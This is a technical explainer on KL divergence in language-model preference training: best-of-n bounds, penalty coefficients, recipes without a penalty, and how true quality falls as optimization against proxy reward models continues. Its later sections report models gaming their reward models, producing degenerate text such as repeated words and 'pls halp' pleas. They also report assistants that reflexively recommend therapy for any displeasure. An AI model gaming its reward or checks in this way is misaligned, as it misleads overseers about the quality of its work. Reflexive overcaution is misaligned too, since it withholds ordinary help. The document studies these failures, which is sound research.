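The derivation assumed that every response has a negligible probability, which isn't always true. The formula circulated for years as an exact result until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher score. However many samples we draw, selection can at most return 1 every time. That would double its probability, so the KL divergence from the original model is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.2 nats for n = 64.

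The formula never underestimates the divergence. To see why, we can lay the responses along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, giving each an interval as wide as its probability under the reference. Best-of-n gives each response a probability equal to the area under $n\,u^{n-1}$ over its interval. The formula's value also depends on where the winning draw fell within the interval, although every point there stands for the same response. By the chain rule, that value is the true divergence plus an average divergence for the position within the interval, which can't be negative.

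The overshoot is small when the same response rarely turns up twice in a batch. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ if no response has a probability above $\delta$. For example, if each token of the most likely 40-token summary has a probability of 0.5, that summary has a probability of about $10^{-12}$, and the overshoot is below 0.01 nats even with 60,000 samples. If each token has a probability of 0.8, however, the upper bound on the overshoot is already 1.1 nats with only 64 samples.

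The formula fails most clearly on short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested it on an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, its value for "What is the capital of France?" was far too high at around 20 samples. In general, if the best-scoring response has probability $\varepsilon$ under the reference, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference can never exceed $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while the formula keeps growing with n. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the selected response's probability under the reference, and it stayed close to the exact value in their numerical examples.

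Ties have the same effect as repeated responses, because equal scores give no basis for choosing between two responses. Mroueh extended the proof to cover ties. They matter most when a program marks answers only as right or wrong. If 1% of the reference's answers are right, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference is at most $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 10 nats for 60,000 samples.

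### Keeping the top k of N

A developer who wants training data may keep the best $k$ of every $N$ responses. The divergence from the reference is easiest to calculate for a fixed cutoff that a share $w$ of the reference's responses pass. Selection makes each passing response $1/w$ times as likely and drops the rest. Every remaining response then has a log ratio of $\log(1/w)$, so the divergence is also $\log(1/w)$. Setting $w=k/N$ gives $\log(N/k)$, or about 2.3 nats for keeping the top 10 of 100.

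In a real batch, the cutoff varies with the samples, and $\log(N/k)$ is an upper bound. For $k=1$, the bound is $\log N$, almost one nat more than the best-of-$N$ formula gives, because the best of $N$ samples isn't always in the top $1/N$ of the reference model's outputs. When $N$ is large, it falls below that top $1/N$ about 37% of the time. The overestimate shrinks if we increase $k$ and keep $N/k$ fixed.

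Drawing until a response passes a fixed cutoff takes fewer samples than best-of-n for the same number of nats, but the result wins slightly less often. Best-of-64 uses 3.2 nats, the same as drawing until a response reaches the top 4.2%, which takes 24 draws on average. The response chosen by the cutoff beats a fresh sample 97.9% of the time, compared with 98.5% for best-of-64.

### How close best-of-n comes to the penalized optimum

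The optimum for training with a KL penalty is instead the reference reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, as derived in the first section. It has the highest average reward possible for its number of nats. If the reward is the rank $u$, the average reward is the win rate, and best-of-n comes very close to the optimum. With the same number of nats as best-of-2, the optimum wins 67.6% of the time, while best-of-2 wins 66.7%. With the same number of nats as best-of-64, the win rates differ by about two in a million.

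Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, get even closer to the optimum by varying the number of samples at random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws one sample plus a Poisson-distributed number of others and keeps the best. To reach a given average rank, it needs at most 0.007 nats more than the optimum, whereas ordinary best-of-n can need 0.023 more. Developers can use it as a practical substitute for the optimum, which they can't sample directly because choosing even one token would require adding up the rewards of every possible continuation.

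Reward models give scores, however, and the spacing between scores affects the optimum but not best-of-n. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, showed that the two distributions are identical only when the score equals a constant plus $\beta(n-1)\log u$. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is then proportional to $u^{n-1}$, which is the best-of-n density up to a constant. Such scores have a fixed maximum and a long tail of low scores. If the long tail is of high scores instead, the optimum can concentrate on a few exceptional responses, while best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely.

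The toy model from the first section shows how best-of-n differs from the penalized optimum when there are only a few possible responses. Best-of-5 gives "Yes gladly" 41% of the time, "Yes." 56% and "No" 3%. It is 0.68 nats from the starting model, although the formula gives 0.81. The penalized optimum was 0.71 nats away and gave 54%, 36% and 10%. Best-of-5 nearly eliminates "No", since a single better draw is enough to beat it, but it returns the best response less often than the optimum does. It still achieves about 93% of the gain in average reward that the optimum would achieve at the same distance. Beirami and colleagues found a similar pattern in an example with three responses, where the distributions were quite different but the win rates at equal KL were almost the same.

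The two distributions become more similar as the number of possible responses grows. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared them on randomly generated cases and found a divergence of at most 0.01 nats when there were more than 1,000 outcomes and n was at most 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, the divergence was still below 0.5 nats. The paper also proves that the two methods converge for long responses if the tokens are independent. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this result to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, provided that the reward is a sum of local contributions. Their theorem concerns the divergence per token, so the total could still grow with length. It also requires n to grow exponentially with length.

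Neither result guarantees anything for a 40-token summary. Mroueh gives a bound for finite n, but the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by β. With rewards between −1 and 1, β at 0.1 and a budget of 18 nats, the bound allows the two distributions to be about 1.5 million nats apart. The evidence that they are close at realistic sizes therefore comes mostly from calculations on simple distributions.

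Soft best-of-n, a modified selection rule, has a firmer guarantee. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this rule, which picks one of the N samples at random with weights $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and approaches the penalized optimum as N grows. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) bound its KL divergence from the reference by a value that levels off at the range of rewards divided by β. The bound in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) also depends on how common high rewards are under the reference. It implies that the divergence of soft best-of-n is never more than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, above that of the optimum.

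All these comparisons take the reward model's scores as the goal. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, consider a reward model that sometimes ranks two responses wrongly. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is still optimal, both in the true win rate it achieves and in the number of samples it needs. An earlier analysis found best-of-n suboptimal, but it measured average true reward and assumed that the reward model's scores were numerically close to the true ones. The new result still depends on choosing n well, because when n is too large, best-of-n picks responses that the reward model overrates.

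### Which n would match a trained model?

For large n the formula is close to $\log n-1$, so $n\approx e^{\mathrm{KL}+1}$, and each additional nat multiplies n by about 2.7. The larger of Stiennon and colleagues' two final summarizers, at 14 nats, corresponds to choosing the best of about 3 million samples, and the smaller one, at 18 nats, to the best of about 180 million. The largest WebGPT model, at 12 nats, corresponds to the best of 440,000. At the 100-nat ceiling for Anthropic's assistants, n would be about $10^{44}$.

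These values of n are minimums, because the formula can overstate how many nats a given n produces. There may be no n that reaches the target. For example, if the best-scoring summary has a probability of one in a million under the supervised model, best-of-n can't exceed 13.8 nats, however large n is.

The smaller summarizer may not write as well as the best of 180 million supervised summaries, even by the reward model's standards. Best-of-n changes probabilities only according to score, whereas training also makes changes that don't affect the score but still add to the KL. Suppose a model learns to open every summary with a phrase that the reference uses once in a thousand, and the phrase has no effect on the reward. If nothing else changes, the model has moved by $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, as far as picking the best of 2,700 samples would move it, but its summaries are no better than a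 single sample from the reference. Gao and colleagues give this kind of change as a reason not to use KL to compare how hard two methods have optimized. Both they and Stiennon and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the model further in KL than best-of-n did for the same gain in reward.

The equivalent n can also understate how much training changed a model. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from one in a billion to 10% and scales down the probabilities of all other responses proportionally. This moves the model only 1.7 nats, about as far as picking the best of 15 samples does. But best-of-15 could raise the probability of that response to at most 15 in a billion.

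## What decides how much divergence a run spends?

In best-of-n, the choice of n caps the divergence before sampling begins. A training run usually has no setting that does this. Its final divergence depends on the penalty coefficient β, how long training lasts and how far each update moves the model, and developers typically learn the value by logging it.

### The coefficient β and the adaptive controller

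If training ran all the way to the optimum of the penalized objective, β and the reward would together fix the divergence. Suppose the scores of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Reweighting by $e^{r/\beta}$ moves the whole curve up by $\sigma^2/\beta$ without changing its width, and the divergence comes to

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

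Halving β would then quadruple the divergence. This is fairly close to what Stiennon and colleagues found in their summarization runs, where the divergence was five times as large with β at 0.05 as with β at 0.10.

For small β, though, the formula gives values that no ordinary run reaches. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards so that $\sigma$ was 1, so the formula would give 50 nats for their β of 0.1 and 556 for their β of 0.03. Real scores don't follow a bell curve that far into the tail, and runs stop well before the optimum.

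That may also be why Ziegler and colleagues sometimes got quite different divergences from runs with the same β but different random seeds. They don't give a cause, but β determines the divergence only at the optimum. In a run that stops earlier, the divergence also depends on the path training takes, which changes with the seed.

The differences made runs hard to compare, so for some experiments the researchers chose the divergence and let β vary. Their controller compares the current divergence $D$ with the target $D^{*}$ and adjusts β by a tenth of the relative error $e$:

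$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta_{\text{old}}\left(1+\frac{e}{10}\right),\qquad e=\frac{D-D^{*}}{D^{*}}.$$

Errors beyond 0.2 in either direction count as 0.2.

With a target of 10 nats, a model at 11 nats has an error of 0.1, so β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but it is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. A new run starts at zero nats, so β falls by 2% per update until the model is within a fifth of the target. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates. If the controller acts once per batch, a run of 2 million continuations has about 1,950 updates, which is plenty of time for β to settle.

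According to Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, most recipes have gone back to a small fixed β or no penalty at all, and Hugging Face has removed the controller from its library.

The same β can also produce a penalty of different strength in different code, as Shah and colleagues' comparison of k1 and k3, described earlier, showed. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the difference grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The correct gradient weights each response by $\log(\pi/\rho)$, whereas the k3 loss used in GRPO weights it by $1-\rho/\pi$. The two agree when the models are close. For a response that training has made 100 times likelier, the correct weight is 4.6 and GRPO's is 0.99. For one made a million times likelier, the correct weight is 13.8 and GRPO's is still about 1, so GRPO's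 penalty hardly strengthens as a response becomes even likelier. But it is too strong for responses that become much less likely, giving a weight of −99 instead of −4.6 to one that is now 100 times less likely. Liu and colleagues treat the whole response as a single choice, while GRPO code applies the formula to each token, where the ratios are usually smaller and the mismatch is milder.

### Steps, learning rate and the limit on each update

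Gao and colleagues ran nearly all their reinforcement learning experiments with no penalty, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. On that pattern, a run that reaches 10 nats after 1,000 steps would be at 2.5 nats after 500 steps and 40 after 2,000.

An argument by Bai and colleagues helps explain why the divergence grows with the square of the number of steps. The divergence is zero at the starting model and can't be negative, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change. If successive updates push in the same direction, the change is proportional to the number of steps, so the divergence grows with the square of that number. If the updates pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the divergence would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. The quadratic growth therefore suggests that the updates mostly pushed in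 the same direction.

On this account, the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, matters as much as the number of steps. Halving either one would cut the divergence to a quarter. Bai and colleagues set the learning rate to 1% of the pretraining rate and halved it every 100,000 samples in the run for their best assistants, but they don't report how these settings affected the divergence. Model size may matter too. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a model with 6 billion parameters had moved less than one with 1.2 billion after the same number of steps.

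Divergence can't keep growing quadratically. If a model collapses to a single response, its divergence is the negative log of that response's probability under the reference, and can't increase unless the response changes. Ziegler and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 with a sentiment classifier and removed the divergence penalty. The model wrote the same gibberish after every prompt they display, including the words "easily easily easily". The classifier's average score corresponded to 99.97% confidence that the text was positive. If the starting model gave each of the response's 24 tokens a probability of one in 10,000, the divergence was about 220 nats. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output produced different gibberish.

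PPO also limits each update. For every sampled token, it computes the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability under the version of the model that generated the sample. With the usual settings, a token with above-average reward stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with below-average reward stops contributing once the ratio falls below 0.8.

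This limits how far the model moves in each batch but not in total, because the next batch is sampled from the updated model and the change is measured from there. A token whose probability grows by a fifth in every batch goes from one in 1,000 to one in two within 35 batches. The limit has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, when the ratio is exactly 1. It matters when training reuses samples, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they went through each batch four times.

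Even so, Gao and colleagues say that in a well-tuned implementation, PPO's limit makes divergence from the starting model grow much more slowly. They don't know why it also appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

### What a penalty changed when everything else stayed the same

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter model several times with different penalties. They measured quality with a gold reward, which training did not optimize. This was the score from a large reward model that stood in for human judgment. Training instead optimized a proxy reward, the score from a smaller reward model trained on the large one's choices.

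Strong penalties made the divergence level off, but at any given divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. The paper compares the effect to early stopping, because a penalized run settled at a point that an unpenalized run passed on its way to larger divergences. At the same divergence, the proxy reward was higher with a penalty, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. For that reason, the paper's other experiments left the penalty out.

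They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), for which they mostly used PPO's defaults. The comparison also covers only one size of trained model and one size of proxy. It is good evidence that a penalty sometimes does no more than stop a run early, but it doesn't show that this is always true. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, for instance, the penalty favored coherent text, which the reward did not.

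With β at 0.001, the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the Anthropic assistants' reward, so something else must have limited their divergence. The effect is even smaller when training compares two responses to the same prompt. If their log ratios differ by 20 nats, the penalty shifts the comparison by 0.02 points, enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to 50.5%. With β at 0.1, the same difference would shift it by 2 points.

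Total divergence was also lower because Bai and colleagues cut off responses at 128 tokens in these runs. At the early summarizers' rate of roughly 0.4 nats per token, a 128-token response would have diverged by about 51 nats.

### Recipes without a penalty

Several recent recipes set β to zero or drop the reference model, but the published reasons for doing so mostly concern verifiable rewards. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese open model, states that its developers removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement" in the reasoning stage, where judge models or evaluation systems mark each answer as right or wrong. A later stage uses reward models to improve general conversation, and the report doesn't mention whether that stage has a penalty. The final stage pulls the model back toward checkpoints from earlier stages, including the supervised one, by rewarding tokens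 that are more likely under those checkpoints. The report also gives a β of 2, but this limits the mismatch between the software that samples responses and the software that trains on them.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains that the Kimi models K1.5 and K2 have a log-ratio term in their objective, but measure it from the current model at each round, not from the starting model. Lambert counts the recipes from K2 to K3 among those without a penalty, and adds that they have no reference model at all. For K2, this is true only if he means a fixed reference model.

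Resetting the reference means that the penalty, too, limits how far the model moves at a time, but not its total distance from the starting point. Gao and colleagues assume that the square roots of the divergences add up across training rounds. On that assumption, ten rounds of 1 nat each would put the model 100 nats from where it started, even though the logged divergence, measured from the latest reference, never exceeded 1 nat.

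*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a recipe for training models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with rewards based only on the outcome of each task. Lambert, a co-author, reports that they tried a small penalty on divergence from the starting model. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. The recipe instead ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling and training copies of the model. Lambert argues that in long tasks with many turns, drift between those copies breaks training more than drift from the starting model does. Shah and colleagues, however, found that the penalty can stabilize training on samples from an outdated copy of the model.

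Of these unpenalized runs, only the OLMo-2-7B run that Lambert shows has a public log of divergence from a base model. Over about a million sampled responses, the reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated. He calls this a healthy shape but gives no value in nats. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, by contrast, the KL grew steadily.

The type of reward may explain the difference. GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, so if a program marks all of them correct, the reward pushes none of them up or down. Reward models give graded scores, so there is nearly always a higher score to train toward.

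The penalized optimum differs in the same way. When answers are only right or wrong, its divergence never exceeds $\log(1/p)$, the same ceiling as best-of-n, however small β becomes. Here $p$ is the reference's chance of a correct answer. At that ceiling every answer is correct, so moving further can't increase the reward. With bell-curve scores, the divergence at the optimum keeps growing as β shrinks.

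When β is exactly zero, this ceiling disappears. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then makes no reference to the base model. A model that gives varied correct answers earns the same reward as one that always gives the same strange but correct answer, though the second may be much further from the base model. Any tendency to end up at the nearer model has to come from the training process, a possibility that a later section discusses.

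Lambert says the penalty now plays a smaller role partly because verifiable rewards carry a lower risk of overoptimization. Some risk remains. When Ivison and colleagues had a language model check their automatically generated tasks, it judged that 76% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. Repairing the tasks improved the trained model. The success of these recipes is weak evidence that preference training doesn't need a penalty, because its reward model only approximates what people want.

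### When a penalty does limit the divergence

A penalty can provide a firm upper bound if the reward gain is known. Suppose the trained model does at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective. Then the reward it gained must cover the penalty it paid:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r]}{\beta}.$$

For a reward gain of 3 points, the bound is 30 nats when β is 0.1 and 100 nats when β is 0.03. With the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, it is 3,000 nats, which is too loose to be useful. The bound holds only if the reference model is fixed and the reward and β are on the same scale.

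So a penalty in the objective is evidence of a small divergence only when β is large compared with the gain in reward. A short run without a penalty can end closer to its starting point than a long run with one.

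## How much reward does each nat buy, and when does more divergence make answers worse?

During preference training, a model's score from the reward model rises roughly in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Bai and colleagues saw this pattern for much of training in all their runs. If it holds, a model that gains one point in its first 4 nats needs another 12 nats to gain a second.

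Their explanation considers a small change to the model. The divergence grows with the square of the change, as the previous section explained. The reward grows in direct proportion to the change, because nobody has optimized the starting model for this reward, so it isn't at a peak, where small changes would barely affect the reward. The reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence.

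Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of training stays in the range where the change is small, but the relation can also hold for large changes. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, eliminating β from the previous section's formulas for the penalized optimum gives a gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ at any distance from the reference.

The lines for models of different sizes also ran roughly parallel when the same reward model scored them all. Bai and colleagues suggest that developers could use this to forecast a large model's results by training a small model, measuring its slope, and applying that slope to the large model's starting score.

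### The most reward a given divergence can buy

Bai and colleagues guessed that the square-root relation might be an upper limit on the reward. Mroueh proved a version of this for light-tailed rewards, meaning that extreme scores are no more common among the reference's responses than under a bell curve. The exact condition is that $\log\mathbb{E}_\rho\,e^{\lambda(r-\mathbb{E}_\rho r)}\le\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every λ. Then, for any trained model π,

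$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)}.$$

The proof starts from the penalized objective in the first section, which never exceeds $\beta\log Z$. For a light-tailed reward, $\beta\log Z$ is at most $\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so the gain is at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. This holds for every positive $\beta$, and $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ minimizes this limit, giving the bound above.

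| KL (nats) | Largest possible gain (standard deviations) | Added by the next nat | Share of reference responses above the new average, for a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 in 44 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.24 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.16 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 50 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 in $10^{23}$ |

The first nat can raise reward by at most 1.4 standard deviations, and the nineteenth by only 0.16. No training algorithm can beat this limit. Mroueh notes that the only way to exceed it is to use a reference model whose rewards have heavier tails. For one class of heavier-tailed rewards, the bound gains an extra term $c\,\mathrm{KL}$, where $c$ measures how heavy the tail is. If $c$ is half a standard deviation, the limit at 8 nats rises from 4 standard deviations to 8.

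The limit applies to any reward, including true quality if that is light-tailed. It would have allowed the two final summarizers of Stiennon and colleagues, which had diverged by 14 and 18 nats, gains as large as 5.3 and 6 standard deviations.

For the penalized optimum, there is an exact formula as well as a bound. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the gain is

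$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]=\beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\rho)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi^*)\right].$$

The derivation starts from the log ratio of the optimum to the reference, which is $r/\beta-\log Z$. Its average over the optimum's responses is the reverse KL, and its average over the reference's responses is minus the forward KL. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels $\log Z$, so the sum of the two divergences equals the gain in average reward divided by $\beta$. In the toy case from the first section, the divergences are 0.71 and 0.68 nats and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the gain is $0.1 \times (0.71 + 0.68) = 0.139$ points.

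This result agrees with the square-root relation when scores follow a bell curve, although the paper presents it as disproving that relation. Both divergences are then $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, and the formula gives exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The exact formula is more useful when scores are skewed or have a maximum, because the square root can then greatly overestimate the reward gain.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues rewrite the gain as a covariance over the reference model's responses, which lets developers estimate the best possible trade-off between reward and KL without training anything. To do this, they sample responses from the reference model, score them, and reweight them by $e^{r/\beta}$ for a range of β. A thousand samples per prompt were usually enough.

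The researchers compared this limit with real methods on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter model, and on safe answers to harmful prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every divergence they tested. PPO and GRPO remained well below it, even in the best runs from a wide search over settings. However, the researchers estimated the limit from 10,000 samples per prompt. Such an estimate can't cover divergences above $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats, so the comparison doesn't reach the 14 to 18 nats of the early summarizers.

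### An experiment with a known true reward

A rising score from the reward model is useful only if the responses get better. Finding out when they stop improving requires measuring true quality at many points during optimization, and that many human labels would be expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used the gold reward from the previous section in place of human judgments.

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The model to be optimized had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human demonstrations. The researchers sampled pairs of its responses and always marked the one with the higher gold score as better. They made 100,000 such comparisons, kept 10% for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two smaller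 proxies because they did barely better than chance.

They then optimized the model's responses against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. They set the starting model's average score to zero, wrote $d$ for $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and fitted a curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

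Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Roughly, α sets how fast true reward rises at the start, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results of a new experiment that went up to 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite. Alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

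### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha_{\text{bon}}-2\beta_{\text{bon}}d$. It reaches zero at

$$d=\frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}^2},$$

where the gold reward is $\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2/(4\beta_{\text{bon}})$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the value of $d$ at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d$, and the peak is at

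$$d=e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=e^{2(\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1)},$$

with a gold reward of $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ times the peak $d$.

Both curves are fairly flat near the top. At half the peak's KL, best-of-n reaches 91% of its largest gain and reinforcement learning reaches 95%. At twice the peak's KL, the figures are 83% and 92%. The gain falls to zero at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. A developer who isn't sure where the peak lies therefore loses little by stopping somewhat early.

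The peak's location in nats depends on the reward model, because the formula's constants vary with it. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The exponential in the formula makes the peak very sensitive to $\beta_{\text{RL}}$. If $\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is 2, the peak comes at 7.4 nats. If a larger proxy lowers $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ by a third, the ratio is 3 and the peak moves to 55 nats. These ratios are only illustrations, but they show why a safe number of nats in one project may be far too many in another. The best-of-n experiments never went past 10 nats, so any decline seen in them began before that point.

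Proxies of every size also improved with more training data once they had more than about 2,000 comparisons, and larger ones generally improved faster. With fewer comparisons, they all performed close to chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

The size of the optimized model mattered much less, though this comparison covers only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter model started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

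The experiment doesn't capture all of the difference between a reward model and a person. The gold and proxy models share an architecture, and the researchers warn that reward models may make correlated mistakes. If so, the proxy and gold scores will sometimes match each other but not human judgments, and true quality could start to fall before the gold score does.

### Why true reward falls instead of levelling off

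Noise in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each point of proxy reward then brings a fixed fraction of a point of true reward, so true reward keeps rising with the proxy. The fraction is the true reward's variance divided by the proxy's, or one half if the noise and true reward have equal variance. In that case, with 8 nats, training on the true reward could raise it by 4 standard deviations, and training on the noisy proxy could raise it by 2.8.

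True reward falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the model moves away from the responses the proxy learned from. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that length is good without limit, and the optimized model will eventually write answers that are too long. They had seen this in other experiments. They attribute most of the β term to errors of this kind and part of the shortfall in α to noise.

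Mroueh derives a similar curve from theory. If the proxy overrates responses by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the divergence, the bound on the true gain changes from $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ to $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}-\delta\,\mathrm{KL}$, where δ is the rate of overrating. This resembles the best-of-n law, $\alpha d-\beta d^2$, but the KL in the subtracted term is that of the model that would be optimal for the true reward.

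Gao and colleagues' experiment included the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer scored highest by a proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado picking up sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, compared with 0.23 and 0.48 for the sponge. The tornado sentence still ranked first among 1,000 samples, but among 30,000 the top answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions vary irregularly like this, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

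### What people thought of the overoptimized summaries

Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall two years earlier, with human judges. They trained summarizers against an earlier version of their reward model with a range of penalty coefficients, then asked labelers to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

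The most heavily optimized model in that series reached 250 nats. The team printed eight of its summaries. One, about a broken refrigerator, includes the words "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and end with a plea such as "pls halp". They are long and badly written, but each still conveys the rough gist of its post.

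The pleas may come from a flaw in the reward model. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset come from relationship forums, where people usually ask for advice. In a separate test, the team added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, the size used for the 250-nat model, preferred the altered summaries 66% of the time. The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, preferred them 25% of the time.

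The summaries had at most 48 tokens, so 250 nats is at least 5.2 nats per token. On a geometric average, the model gave each token it produced about 180 times the probability that the supervised model gave it. For the final 1.3B summarizer, the factor was about 1.5. Measured by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the better scale for comparing reward, the 250-nat model moved less than four times as far as the final summarizer.

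Even moderate optimization makes a reward model less informative. The larger reward model agreed with labelers on 70% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised model, but on only 62% of comparisons between summaries from the preference-trained model. Much of this drop must come from the comparisons getting harder, because agreement among labelers also fell, from 71% to 60%.

Scores other than learned reward models can fail in this way too. The team also used best-of-n to optimize ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Human preference for the summaries peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, than when the team optimized the reward models.

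Early in their project, Bai and colleagues noticed that many of their assistant models were overoptimized. These models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the preference data, where the reward model had seen few examples, while their helpfulness scores were in the middle. A single run had therefore gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness, which can't be seen from its total divergence. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that called for helpfulness.

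They also looked for earlier warning signs by splitting their preference data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained assistants to score well on one reward model and tracked their scores on the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the second fell behind. Larger reward models were more robust. This check needs no new human labels, but it misses any mistakes that the two reward models share.

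### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n at equal KL

Reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward, and Gao and colleagues found that it also needs more to go past the peak. They suggest that this is because best-of-n searches near the starting model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the previous step produced, so the divergence accumulates.

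Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL. Reinforcement learning has the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but then peaks at a higher gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues similarly reported that people judged PPO and best-of-n summaries to be of similar quality when their average reward model scores were the same.

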